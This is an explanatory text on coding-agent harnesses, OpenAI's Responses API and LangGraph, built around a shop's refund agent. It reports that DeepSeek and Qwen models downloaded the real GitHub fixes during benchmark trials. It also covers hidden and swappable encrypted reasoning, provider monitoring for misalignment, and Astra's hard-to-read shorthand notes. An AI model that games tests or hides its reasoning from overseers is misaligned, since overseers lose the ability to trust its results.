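The usual minimal loop in these tests is mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines long (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*), and its only tool is bash, a Linux command line. The project's page for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with automated tests to check the agent's code. Vals AI, which runs many models through mini-SWE-agent, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.0%. These scores are high, but they don't show how the same models would have done with a larger harness.

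Liu and Han tested this by running seven models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop, and in two full products, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They also repeated runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They cut off internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, averaged over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Even Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on the hard tasks in Anthropic's own harness, where it passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, than in mini-SWE-agent, where it passed 37.

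*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. The test ran four models on 58 chains of coding requests, once with mini-SWE-agent and once with each of three fuller harnesses. None of the fuller harnesses raised any model's success rate, and in five of the twelve comparisons the fuller harness did clearly worse.

A minimal loop is not enough when the history outgrows the context window. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with windows of different sizes, using a harness whose parts they could switch on and off. With a window of 32,000 tokens, shortening or summarizing old history raised the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was only 2.7 points because few runs filled the window.

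*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a window of 20,480 tokens. One version of the harness kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results by a fixed rule and stepped in when the model repeated itself. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks and the first solved 43, but with a window of 262,144 tokens their results were close. A refund conversation is unlikely to fill a large modern window, but an agent that reads months of courier correspondence might.

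Weaker models also need more help from the tools. Fan and colleagues compared bash alone with a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved with a 128,000-token context window. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash only |
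|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model often called tools that had been removed, and these calls ended 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench. The largest model did better with bash alone, at about half the cost on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral's model needed the full set of tools on one benchmark but did better without it on the other, so a developer can't choose tools based only on the model's strength.

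Some differences come from details that a developer could easily miss. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses in Liu and Han's test by 8 to 9 points. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and it failed 33 of the 34 trials that ended this way. With a different model, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. The refund loop above also mishandles truncated replies, because it treats one without a tool call as the final message to the customer.

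Other studies report larger effects. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in all four harnesses. This comparison is between full products, so it is better evidence of the risk of pairing a model with the wrong harness than of the effect of short loops. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) includes a minimal loop. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex, but these scores come from public leaderboard submissions rather than a controlled experiment, so the harness may not be the only difference.

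*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. These tasks were closer to the shop's work and included business operations. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Each combination ran only once, and picking the best and worst of seven noisy scores exaggerates the smaller gaps, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 39 points. A developer who adopts a harness should therefore test it with the model they intend to use.

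Harnesses differ more consistently in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. The main reason is that the harness resends everything with each call. If the instructions and tool descriptions take $P$ tokens and each step adds $a$ tokens to the history, a run of $n$ steps reads

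$$nP + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. Claude Code's $P$ is 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's is 800, so the short loop ought to be cheaper. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps on average, against 104 for Claude Code. If every step added 500 tokens in both, the short loop would read about 5.0 million tokens and Claude Code 4.4 million. In the actual runs, too, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with this model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with a harness called Pi. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of a long history without removing it.

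The largest reported gap in token use between harnesses is doubtful. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. They found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their success rates were at most 8 points apart. But Goose's total with one of the models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for a program that resends its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev relied on the totals each harness reported, and they name differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. The token counts on the provider's bill are a better basis for comparing costs.

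## OpenAI's Responses API and state kept by the provider

The Responses API can store a conversation on OpenAI's servers and run several rounds of the agent loop within a single request. OpenAI previously offered both in its Assistants API, which it has since retired.

### The Assistants API and its end

OpenAI launched its Completions API in 2020 and Chat Completions in 2023, according to VentureBeat. The Assistants API, released late in 2023, moved storage of the conversation history from the developer to OpenAI. A developer created an assistant, which held the instructions and tools, and a thread, which held one conversation. To get a reply, the developer added the customer's message to the thread and started a run, during which OpenAI called the model. The developer's code then had to track the run's status until the run finished or needed the result of a function.

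The refund agent would have needed all three kinds of object to answer one complaint about a kettle, and many developers found the design too complex. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), which announced the Responses API that March, says OpenAI used feedback on the Assistants API to make the new API more flexible, faster and easier to use. It doesn't list the developers' complaints, but they had presumably found the old API rigid and slow as well.

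OpenAI formally deprecated the Assistants API on August 26, 2025, and scheduled its shutdown for August 26, 2026. Developers who had built on it had to rewrite their code and move every conversation they wanted to keep, while those who used Chat Completions with their own database didn't, because OpenAI still supports that API.

### Several steps in one request

Suppose the shop rebuilds its refund agent on the Responses API, and a customer writes that a $64 kettle never arrived. The agent has three tools: OpenAI's hosted file search, which searches the shop's refund policy; a tracking tool on the courier's server; and the shop's own refund function. The courier's server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models over a network.

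1. The shop sends its instructions, the customer's message and the list of tools.
2. The model calls file search. OpenAI runs the search on its own servers and adds the matching passages to the model's context.
3. The model calls the tracking tool. OpenAI's servers contact the courier's server directly and learn that the courier lost the parcel.
4. The model calls the refund function. Only the shop can run this, so OpenAI ends the response and returns it.

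By this point OpenAI has called the model three times and two tools have run, while the shop's code has done nothing since it sent the first request. The shop now checks the amount, pays the refund and sends the result in a second request. The model then writes to the customer. A hand-written loop would have needed four requests instead of two.

The Responses API returns a list of items, each with a type such as `message`, `reasoning` or `function_call`, whereas a single message in Chat Completions can hold both text and tool calls. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* tells developers not to treat every item as a message, and to return each function result with the `call_id` of the call it answers. Developers have to turn on strict mode in Chat Completions, but the Responses API tries it for every function. If a schema isn't compatible, the API falls back to ordinary generation and marks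 the tool `strict: false` in the response, which the shop's code should check for.

The shop's `allowed` check, which the hand-written loop ran before every tool call, here runs only before the refund. This hardly matters for file search, which only reads the shop's own policy. The courier's server is riskier because it receives whatever arguments the model writes, perhaps including the customer's address, and its answer could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI therefore offers a `require_approval` setting for remote servers. When it is on, the response ends with an approval request containing the proposed call, and OpenAI contacts the server only after the developer's next request allows it. The shop's code can make that decision without a person, but each lookup then takes an extra request.

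Developers can also restrict the tools in advance. Open Responses' *Specification*, an open standard based on OpenAI's API, defines an `allowed_tools` field that limits which tools the model can use in one request. Servers must reject calls to any others. The standard also calls for a record of every hosted tool call, with its arguments, status and result. The shop can see afterwards what the model searched for, although it couldn't stop the search.

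OpenAI has since moved more of the loop into the request. GPT-5.6 can write JavaScript that runs in a hosted runtime, where it calls several tools and passes results between them. A beta feature also lets the model coordinate sub-agents in parallel. GPT-6 models can keep working while a slow function runs. If a refund needs an employee's approval, the model could meanwhile answer the customer's question about delivery times. The shop's application still runs the function and keeps track of the pending call.

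### Who keeps the history

Developers have three ways to carry a conversation from one request to the next. The shop can keep the history itself, adding each response's items to a list and resending the whole list with each request. It can chain responses by sending only the new items and the previous response's ID, and OpenAI loads the rest. Or it can create a conversation, which is a stored object with a permanent ID that works across sessions, devices and jobs, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*. Chaining also allows two requests to continue from the same earlier response, so the shop could test two wordings of an instruction on the same complaint.

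Chaining requests by ID carries over earlier messages and tool results, but not the top-level `instructions` field. If the shop's $100 limit is in that field, its code has to send the field with every request. Otherwise, the model won't receive the limit after the first request.

Even when OpenAI stores the history, it bills all earlier input in a chain as input tokens, so the formula for a growing history in the hand-written loop applies here too. Caching, the discount for text the provider has recently processed, can lower the bill. OpenAI reports that cache use improved by 40% to 80% over Chat Completions in internal tests. Prashant Mital, its head of applied AI, wrote in posts quoted by VentureBeat that cache rates went "from 40-80% on some workloads". An improvement of 40% is very different from a rise from 40% to 80%, so developers should measure the saving on their own traffic.

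Long conversations eventually need compaction. When the context exceeds a token threshold set by the developer, OpenAI compacts the history on its servers and returns the result as an encrypted item. In the sample output in OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the user's message is still readable and everything else is in a single encrypted block. If compaction dropped an earlier $60 refund, the shop couldn't tell from the block and would need its own record of refunds. Few refund conversations will get that long, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens.

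### Reasoning the developer cannot read

OpenAI's reasoning models generate tokens to work through a problem before they answer and between tool calls. Developers can't see these tokens, but OpenAI charges for them at the output rate, and they take up space in the context window. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the developer could read only about a seventh of the output.

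Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, though for some models they first have to verify their organization with OpenAI. They can also get the reasoning itself in encrypted form, which they can store and send back but not read.

Sending the reasoning back helps because the model otherwise has to start again after each tool call. Suppose the refund agent works out that an order contained two kettles, that the shop has already refunded one, and that the complaint concerns the other, and then looks up the parcel. If the next model call includes only the messages and the lookup result, the model has to work all this out again and may get it wrong. OpenAI therefore advises developers to return every reasoning item since the customer's last message. By default, models before GPT-5.6 use only the reasoning from the current turn, while GPT-5.6 also uses any reasoning still available from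 earlier turns. Developers can limit GPT-5.6 to the current turn's reasoning, which makes sense if the customer is now asking about an unrelated product.

The benefit of using the Responses API varies. OpenAI reports that in an internal test it improved SWE-bench results by 3% over Chat Completions with the same prompt and setup, but doesn't say whether this means 3 percentage points.

Hidden reasoning makes mistakes harder to investigate. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the shop can see the tool calls, their results and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, but it can't check that summary against the reasoning itself. The shop can drop old reasoning but can't correct a mistake in it. Editing the rest of the history is also riskier, because OpenAI tells developers to preserve the history that produced any reasoning they send back.

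Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) tested how well the encryption protects these blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies' APIs rejected every altered block but accepted unaltered blocks from earlier in a session, from other sessions and even from other accounts. OpenAI also accepted blocks from a different model. If the shop keeps the history in the customer's browser, a customer could replace a reasoning block with one from another conversation, and the shop couldn't read either block to notice the swap. Keeping the history on the shop's server, or at OpenAI, prevents this.

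Some of the oversight has moved to the provider. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says the company monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and triggers alerts when necessary. This monitoring may catch a problem the shop would miss, but OpenAI doesn't know the shop's refund rules.

### Using the API without stored data

OpenAI stores responses by default. A developer can turn this off with `store: false`, and OpenAI does so automatically for organizations with a zero data retention agreement. With storage off, the developer sends the whole history, including the encrypted reasoning, with each request. OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. Server-side compaction also works with storage off. A business that needs zero data retention, which the Agents API doesn't offer, may therefore be able to use the Responses API.

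Responses can also be chained without being stored. Under the Open Responses standard, a server can hold the latest response in memory while a WebSocket, a continuous network connection, stays open, which it can do for at most 60 minutes. If the connection breaks, the response is lost and the shop has to send the full history again, so it still needs its own copy.

The setting applies only to OpenAI's storage of responses. File search still requires the shop's documents to be in OpenAI's file storage, and the courier may keep any data its server receives.

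### What now works only in the Responses API

When OpenAI launched the Responses API, it told developers who didn't need built-in tools that they could "confidently continue using Chat Completions". With the newest models, however, even developers who use only their own functions may have to switch to Responses. The table shows what OpenAI allowed on its GPT-6 models in November 2026.

| Model | Can it call tools in Chat Completions? | Can the developer set temperature or top-p? |
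|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | No | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |

Log-probabilities are also unavailable whenever reasoning is on. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they have lost the same sampling controls as Anthropic's recent models. (OpenAI's migration guide gives the opposite rule for tools in Chat Completions from GPT-5.4 onwards, that they don't work with reasoning off. Its own sample code for GPT-5.6 turns reasoning off to call a function, so the sentence is probably a mistake.)

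Developers also need the Responses API for the sub-agent beta, for hosted tools such as file search and code execution, and for pro mode, which uses more computation on a single answer.

Some developers have resisted the move. VentureBeat quotes a founder who told Mital that the team wanted "fine-grained control" and built its own context. Mital replied that all of this was possible in the Responses API, which he called a superset of the older one. He was mostly right, since the shop can turn off storage, offer only its own functions and run the same loop as before, with its checks in the same places. But the Responses API isn't strictly a superset, because it dropped the parameter that returns several alternative replies to one request. Someone who wants ten product slogans has to send ten requests or ask for all ten in one reply. OpenAI's comparison from August 2026 also lists audio as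 "Coming soon".

### Open Responses and other providers

Open Responses, published in January 2026, turns the design of OpenAI's Responses API into a standard that any provider can adopt, so that code written for the API can be moved more easily to providers that do. Its launch partners include OpenRouter, Hugging Face and vLLM. In *Open Responses*, Willison (2026) says he had hoped for a standard based on Chat Completions, which many products had already copied, but accepted the newer Responses API because OpenAI had designed it with reasoning in mind. The project provides tests for servers, but Willison, who planned to write a client library, pointed out that it had none for clients.

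The standard covers the format of messages, function calls, errors and streamed output, so the shop could send its refund function to another provider's model with few changes to its code. InfoQ says one aim of the project is to make it easier to switch between proprietary and open models.

The shop's history is harder to move. Each provider can encrypt reasoning in its own way, or return readable text, a summary or nothing instead. A new provider can't decrypt OpenAI's reasoning or compaction blocks, or access conversations stored at OpenAI. Hosted tools also differ between providers, and Open Responses advises developers to treat any history that contains a provider's own item types as specific to that provider. A shop that expects to switch should keep readable copies of messages and tool results. If it ran an open-weight model on its own server, it could also read the reasoning.

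Google and Anthropic offer some of the same features. Google's Interactions API, which entered public beta in December 2025, can store the history and continue from an earlier interaction's ID. Anthropic runs server tools such as web search during a Messages API request, but the developer still sends the history each time, and Anthropic stores sessions only in Claude Managed Agents. Both companies also return protected reasoning data for the developer to send back, but in different formats. According to a comment in *reasoning.rs*, a file in the clark_agent software library, Google attaches a signature to a part of the message, while Anthropic attaches one to a block of reasoning.

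### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. The table gives the scores on the semi-private games, the gap between them in percentage points, and the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000.

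| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

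The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 percentage points at max effort to 80.5 at low effort. The model is the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the harness caused the gap on these games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered an explanation in July for the poor score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that these settings match how it trains and deploys its models.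 ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare providers, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using that harness. Both positions are reasonable, because a developer choosing a model for a product needs to know how it performs with the provider's features, while someone comparing two models needs the same harness for both.

News coverage often confused the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself published, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, still a very large improvement.

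ARC Prize's two scores can't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction, because the Provider Adapter uses both. They also don't show that the provider has to store the history, since a developer who keeps it and sends back the encrypted reasoning gives the model the same information. OpenAI's features may not be the only way to get such a score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% without the harness, though it is reporting on its own product.

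The gap is also a poor guide to what the shop would gain. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules over many moves, so losing its earlier reasoning hurts it more there than on most tasks. But the refund agent finishes in four model calls, and the shop's instructions already contain the rules. On programming tasks, OpenAI reported a gain of 3% from keeping the reasoning.

The higher-scoring runs were also harder for a person to inspect. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read the notes Astra carried forward, though some were in a private shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In the Provider Adapter runs, Astra also carried forward reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see.

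## LangChain, LangGraph and the price of an independent framework

A shop that leaves OpenAI's Responses API can't take its encrypted reasoning and compacted history with it. Frameworks from outside companies are meant to make such moves easier by offering one interface to many providers' models. In Deep Agents, a harness from the company LangChain, the developer names the model in a string such as `google_genai:gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. The shop could move its refund agent to a Claude or GPT model by changing that string, without changing its refund function or order lookup.

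A framework also comes with an agent loop and connectors to databases and other services. *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025) lists other features a framework can provide: memory within and between conversations, pauses for human approval, tracing, streaming, recovery from crashes, and a way to rerun a task from an earlier step. Harrison Chase runs LangChain, but he concedes that developers who don't need these features, or would rather build them themselves, may not need a framework. He says storing a conversation isn't very complicated.

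*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 100 open-source agent frameworks and reports that over 80% of developers have trouble finding the one that suits them.

### How the early LangChain hid the prompt

LangChain's first library became popular in 2023, when few developers knew how to connect a model to their own data. Its agent class took a model, a prompt and some tools, and did the rest internally. According to Chase, such classes gain more and more parameters, until developers have to edit the class's source code to see or change what the model receives. He thinks agents fail more often because they get the wrong context than because the model is too weak, so a framework shouldn't hide the context. If the class added an instruction to complete every request, and the shop could see only the instructions it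 had written itself, it would struggle to explain why the agent kept offering refunds above $100.

Anthropic and Dex Horthy made the same complaint about frameworks in general. Chase's is somewhat more credible because he was criticizing his own product, though by then he was also promoting its replacement, LangGraph.

LangGraph is a lower-level framework in which the developer writes each step as an ordinary function and decides what follows it. Chase (2026) writes in *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* that the company also rewrote the original LangChain in 2025 to simplify it. LangChain and Deep Agents now run on LangGraph, so a developer can start with a ready-made loop and move down a layer when the loop is too restrictive.

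### State, nodes and checkpoints

A LangGraph program has a state (a set of named values) and nodes (functions that read the state and return changes to it). Edges determine which node runs next, and can be fixed or depend on the state. The shop's graph might have a `model` node that calls the model, a `check` node that compares the proposed refund with the limit, an `approve` node for larger amounts and a `pay` node. A conditional edge after `check` leads to `pay` or `approve`. The model can't skip the check, because no edge runs from `model` to `pay`.

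By default, a node's change overwrites the old value. Suppose `refunded` is 60 and the agent refunds another $30 on the same order. If the node returns 30, `refunded` becomes 30, and the next check will allow a further $70. The developer can prevent this by attaching a reducer, a function that combines the old and new values, here by adding them. The reducer also applies to manual corrections, so an employee who tries to correct a total of 90 to 80 by entering 80 will get 170.

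The state belongs to a thread, which is LangGraph's name for one stored conversation. A customer who starts a new conversation gets a new thread with an empty state, where `refunded` is zero again. The `check` node should therefore look up earlier refunds in the shop's order records.

LangGraph runs the graph in super-steps. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, while nodes that run in sequence each get their own. If the developer has attached a checkpointer, which writes to storage, LangGraph saves a checkpoint of the whole state after each super-step. If the order lookup and the courier lookup run in parallel and only the courier's server fails, LangGraph keeps the result of the order lookup and repeats only the courier lookup.

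Checkpoints can cause an agent to send the same refund twice in two ways. First, an employee might replay last week's conversation from an earlier checkpoint to find out what went wrong. LangChain warns that replay reruns every later node, including its calls to outside systems, so it could send the refund again. Second, a crash can erase the record that a refund was sent. LangGraph's JavaScript edition has three settings for how promptly it saves checkpoints, and even the safest can lose recent ones if the program crashes. If `pay` has sent the money but the checkpoint is missing, LangGraph will run `pay` again. The idempotency key from the hand-written loop prevents the second refund in both cases, as long as the payment system still has the key on record.

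An explicit graph also takes work to maintain. In *Agent-Native by Design*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent with LangChain and LangGraph in which the model chooses, after running the tests, whether to edit again or finish. To let the model also go back to exploring the code, the developer has to add that option to the graph's edges, the list of answers the model may give, and the descriptions of those answers. The paper argues for the team's own programming language, Jac, and admits that a helper function could generate all three.

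### Pausing a refund for approval

A node can pause the graph by calling `interrupt` with a question. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, LangGraph then saves the state, passes the question to the program that started the run, and waits indefinitely. To continue, the program calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the answer. The employee who has to approve a refund can answer days later, and the shop can restart its server in the meantime if the checkpoints are in a database.

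Suppose a customer wants $140 back for a coffee machine. The shop decides to pay the first $100 immediately, since that is within the agent's limit, and to ask an employee about the rest.

```python
def approve(state):
    pay(state["order_id"], 100)
    rest = state["amount"] - 100
    ok = interrupt(f"Refund a further ${rest}?")
    if ok:
        pay(state["order_id"], rest)
    return {"refunded": 100 + (rest if ok else 0)}
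```

1. The node pays $100 and reaches `interrupt`, which stops the function by raising an exception. LangGraph catches the exception and saves the state.
2. The employee approves, and the shop's program calls the graph again with the answer `True`.
3. LangGraph starts the node again from its first line, so it pays another $100.
4. This time `interrupt` returns `True` at once, and the node pays the remaining $40.

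The customer has received $240, while the state records $140. If the employee had refused, the customer would still have received $200. The node starts over after every answer, so a second question in the same node would add a third payment of $100.

The exception ends the function, so LangGraph has to run it again from the start, even though the code looks as if it would continue from the line where it stopped. LangChain documents this clearly and tells developers to put actions after the interrupt or in a separate node. In a thread on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer whose team had run into the problem complained that splitting each node in two felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but it also switches on during ordinary retries.

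An idempotency key doesn't fix this version of the node. If the shop builds the key from the case number and the item, as it should for the hand-written loop, the payment system will block the repeated $100, but it will also block the legitimate $40 because it has the same key. It is better to ask about the full amount first and make a single payment in the next node. That node still needs the key in case it crashes after paying.

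Two other mistakes can let a payment through without approval. If the developer wraps `interrupt` in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and the graph never pauses. If the handler is badly written, the agent might then make the payment. When a node contains several interrupts, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order alone. For example, a node might ask "Is the item damaged?" only if the customer hasn't sent a photo, and then ask "Refund $140?". An employee answers yes to the first question. If a photo has arrived in the meantime and the node checks for it again, it skips the first question, LangGraph applies the "yes" to the second, and the agent pays a refund that nobody approved.

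Even when the pause works correctly, the shop still has to do some checks itself. LangChain advises developers to look up prices, stock and policies again after a long wait, since a colleague may have refunded the customer by phone in the meantime. The developer can give `interrupt` a schema for the answer, so that an employee can return an approval together with a lower amount. Without a schema, LangGraph passes on whatever value it receives. The shop's program also has to check that the person who clicked the button had permission to do so.

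The hand-written loop would have needed its own code to save and resume the conversation. LangGraph handles this, but the developer has to learn how it restarts a node, because that behavior isn't visible in the function's code.

### What developers complain about

Two studies have examined the problems developers report with frameworks in general. Wang, Xu and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects on GitHub, each with more than 10 stars and created or updated between 2022 and July 2025, and analyzed 8,710 discussions from them. They sorted the problems into four groups:

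- **Logic.** Problems with deciding when a task should end, including infinite loops, made up 25.6%.
- **Performance.** These were 25% of all problems and included lost conversation history and memory errors.
- **Versions.** Conflicts after an update affected over 23% of projects.
- **Tools.** Permission errors, API limits and mismatched libraries accounted for 14%.

These figures don't add up to a whole, partly because one counts projects and the others count problems. A further comparison of ten frameworks, based on 11,910 discussions, found LangChain easy for beginners and good for quick prototypes. But LangChain tied for the highest maintenance burden with AutoGen, a framework for conversations between several agents.

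In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) started with all 15,822 issues filed against five frameworks between January 2023 and March 2026. They kept those that the maintainers had labeled as bugs or feature requests, and five experts then discarded the uninformative ones. Each expert independently classified all of the remaining 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests. In 76% of the bug reports, the main symptom was incorrect functionality rather than a crash or another kind of failure. About a quarter of the bugs had causes related to the framework's programming interface. Nearly half of the feature requests were for improvements to existing functionality.

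For the shop, the 76% is the most useful of these numbers, because monitoring that only detects crashes would miss a framework bug that makes the agent skip a step or lose a value. Zhu and colleagues also found that 92% of the bugs appeared while the agent was acting on its own, but this is less informative because their category covers reasoning, decisions and tool calls, which is most of what an agent does.

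Neither study can show that frameworks cause more trouble than they save. Public reports come from people who ran into a problem, and nobody knows how many others used the same feature successfully. LangChain accounts for 57% of the issues Zhu and colleagues started from, which may only reflect how many people use it. Teams that write their own loops also have bugs, but they fix them in private. Zhu and colleagues also count failures caused by developers misusing a framework. The data from Wang, Xu and colleagues ends too early to cover the rewritten LangChain. They also describe LangGraph's workflows as acyclic (without loops), although LangGraph allows loops and they say it was created because LangChain had trouble with them.

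Hu avoided the bias of relying on complaints by reading the code and technical documents of 70 projects, with the help of AI agents that followed a fixed protocol. Projects with stronger isolation for running code also tended to have more structured rules about what an agent may do. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether adding a sandbox will lead to better rules. Most projects kept their tools in a registry, a list where the harness looks up each function.

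### Checking an agent's code before it runs

Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, normally follows calls from one function to another. In an agent that can issue refunds, no line of code calls the refund function directly. The developer puts the function in a list of tools, and the model may or may not select it later. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyzer that can interpret these lists in five frameworks, including LangGraph. It produces a graph of a program's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies, including approvals and guardrails.

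Part of this graph records which agents can reach which tools:

$$T \subseteq A \times (G \cup \{\bot\}) \times (A \cup C)$$

$A$ is the set of agents, $G$ the control policies and $C$ the tools. Each element of $T$ is a possible step from an agent to a tool or to another agent, and $\bot$ means no policy guards the step. For the shop, (refund agent, approval, pay) would be a guarded payment, and (refund agent, $\bot$, pay) would mean the agent can pay without approval. The analyzer also tracks where text can travel, so it can look for ways a customer's message might reach a powerful tool.

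In one of their examples, a research agent can search the web and hand a conversation to a second agent, which can send email. The two share a stored session. The graph shows that the research agent can cause an email to be sent through the second agent, which a developer who looked only at the research agent's own tools would miss. It also shows that the email tool requires approval every time.

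Wang, Hou and colleagues ran the analyzer on 5,399 real agent programs and found 238 risks of this kind, so at most 4.4% of the programs had one. The analyzer can't predict the model's output, so it has to consider every route the code permits, and the model might never take the routes it reports as risks. It may also raise a false alarm when the protection is an ordinary `if` statement inside the refund function, since that doesn't look like one of the framework's policies.

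Chase has argued that an agent's logic is in its traces, because the code doesn't determine what the agent will do. Traces are the only record of what happened, but they don't show routes that no customer has used yet. The graph does, so a company with twenty agents could use it to list every agent that can reach the payment system before any of them makes a payment.

What the company can learn from the graph depends on how the developer built the agent. In the shop's LangGraph program, the edges show that `check` comes before `pay`. If the shop rebuilt the agent as a simple loop in which the model picks from a list of tools, the analysis would show that the agent can reach the payment tool, but it couldn't rule out that the agent would pay before looking up the order. LangChain has been moving toward such loops with Deep Agents, arguing that newer models can make more of the decisions.

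### Do independent frameworks hold back the best models?

In its April 2026 announcement of a new version of its own Agents SDK, OpenAI complained that provider-neutral frameworks underuse the best models. This is plausible, because providers train their models with particular tools, and a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones. But the announcement contains no benchmark. Its evidence is a quotation from an engineer at Oscar Health, a health insurer, who says the new SDK made it possible to automate work on clinical records that "previous approaches" couldn't handle reliably. The engineer doesn't identify those approaches, so they may not have included an independent framework.

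Two weeks later, LangChain conceded part of the point without mentioning OpenAI. *Tuning Deep Agents to Work Well with Different Models* (Trivedy and Daugherty, 2026) says that no single harness can be best for every model. Deep Agents had previously used the same built-in prompts and tools for all models, but it now has profiles that adjust both to each one. With OpenAI's Codex models, for example, it uses the file-editing tool that OpenAI's prompting guide recommends and renames its command-line tool to match. For Claude Opus 4.7, LangChain changed mainly the prompts. The table shows the effect of these changes and an earlier result from February. Tau2-bench tests whether an agent follows instructions and uses tools over a long conversation.

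| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult part of tau2-bench | GPT-5.3 Codex | 33% | 53% |
| Difficult part of tau2-bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.2 Codex | 52.8% | 66.5% |

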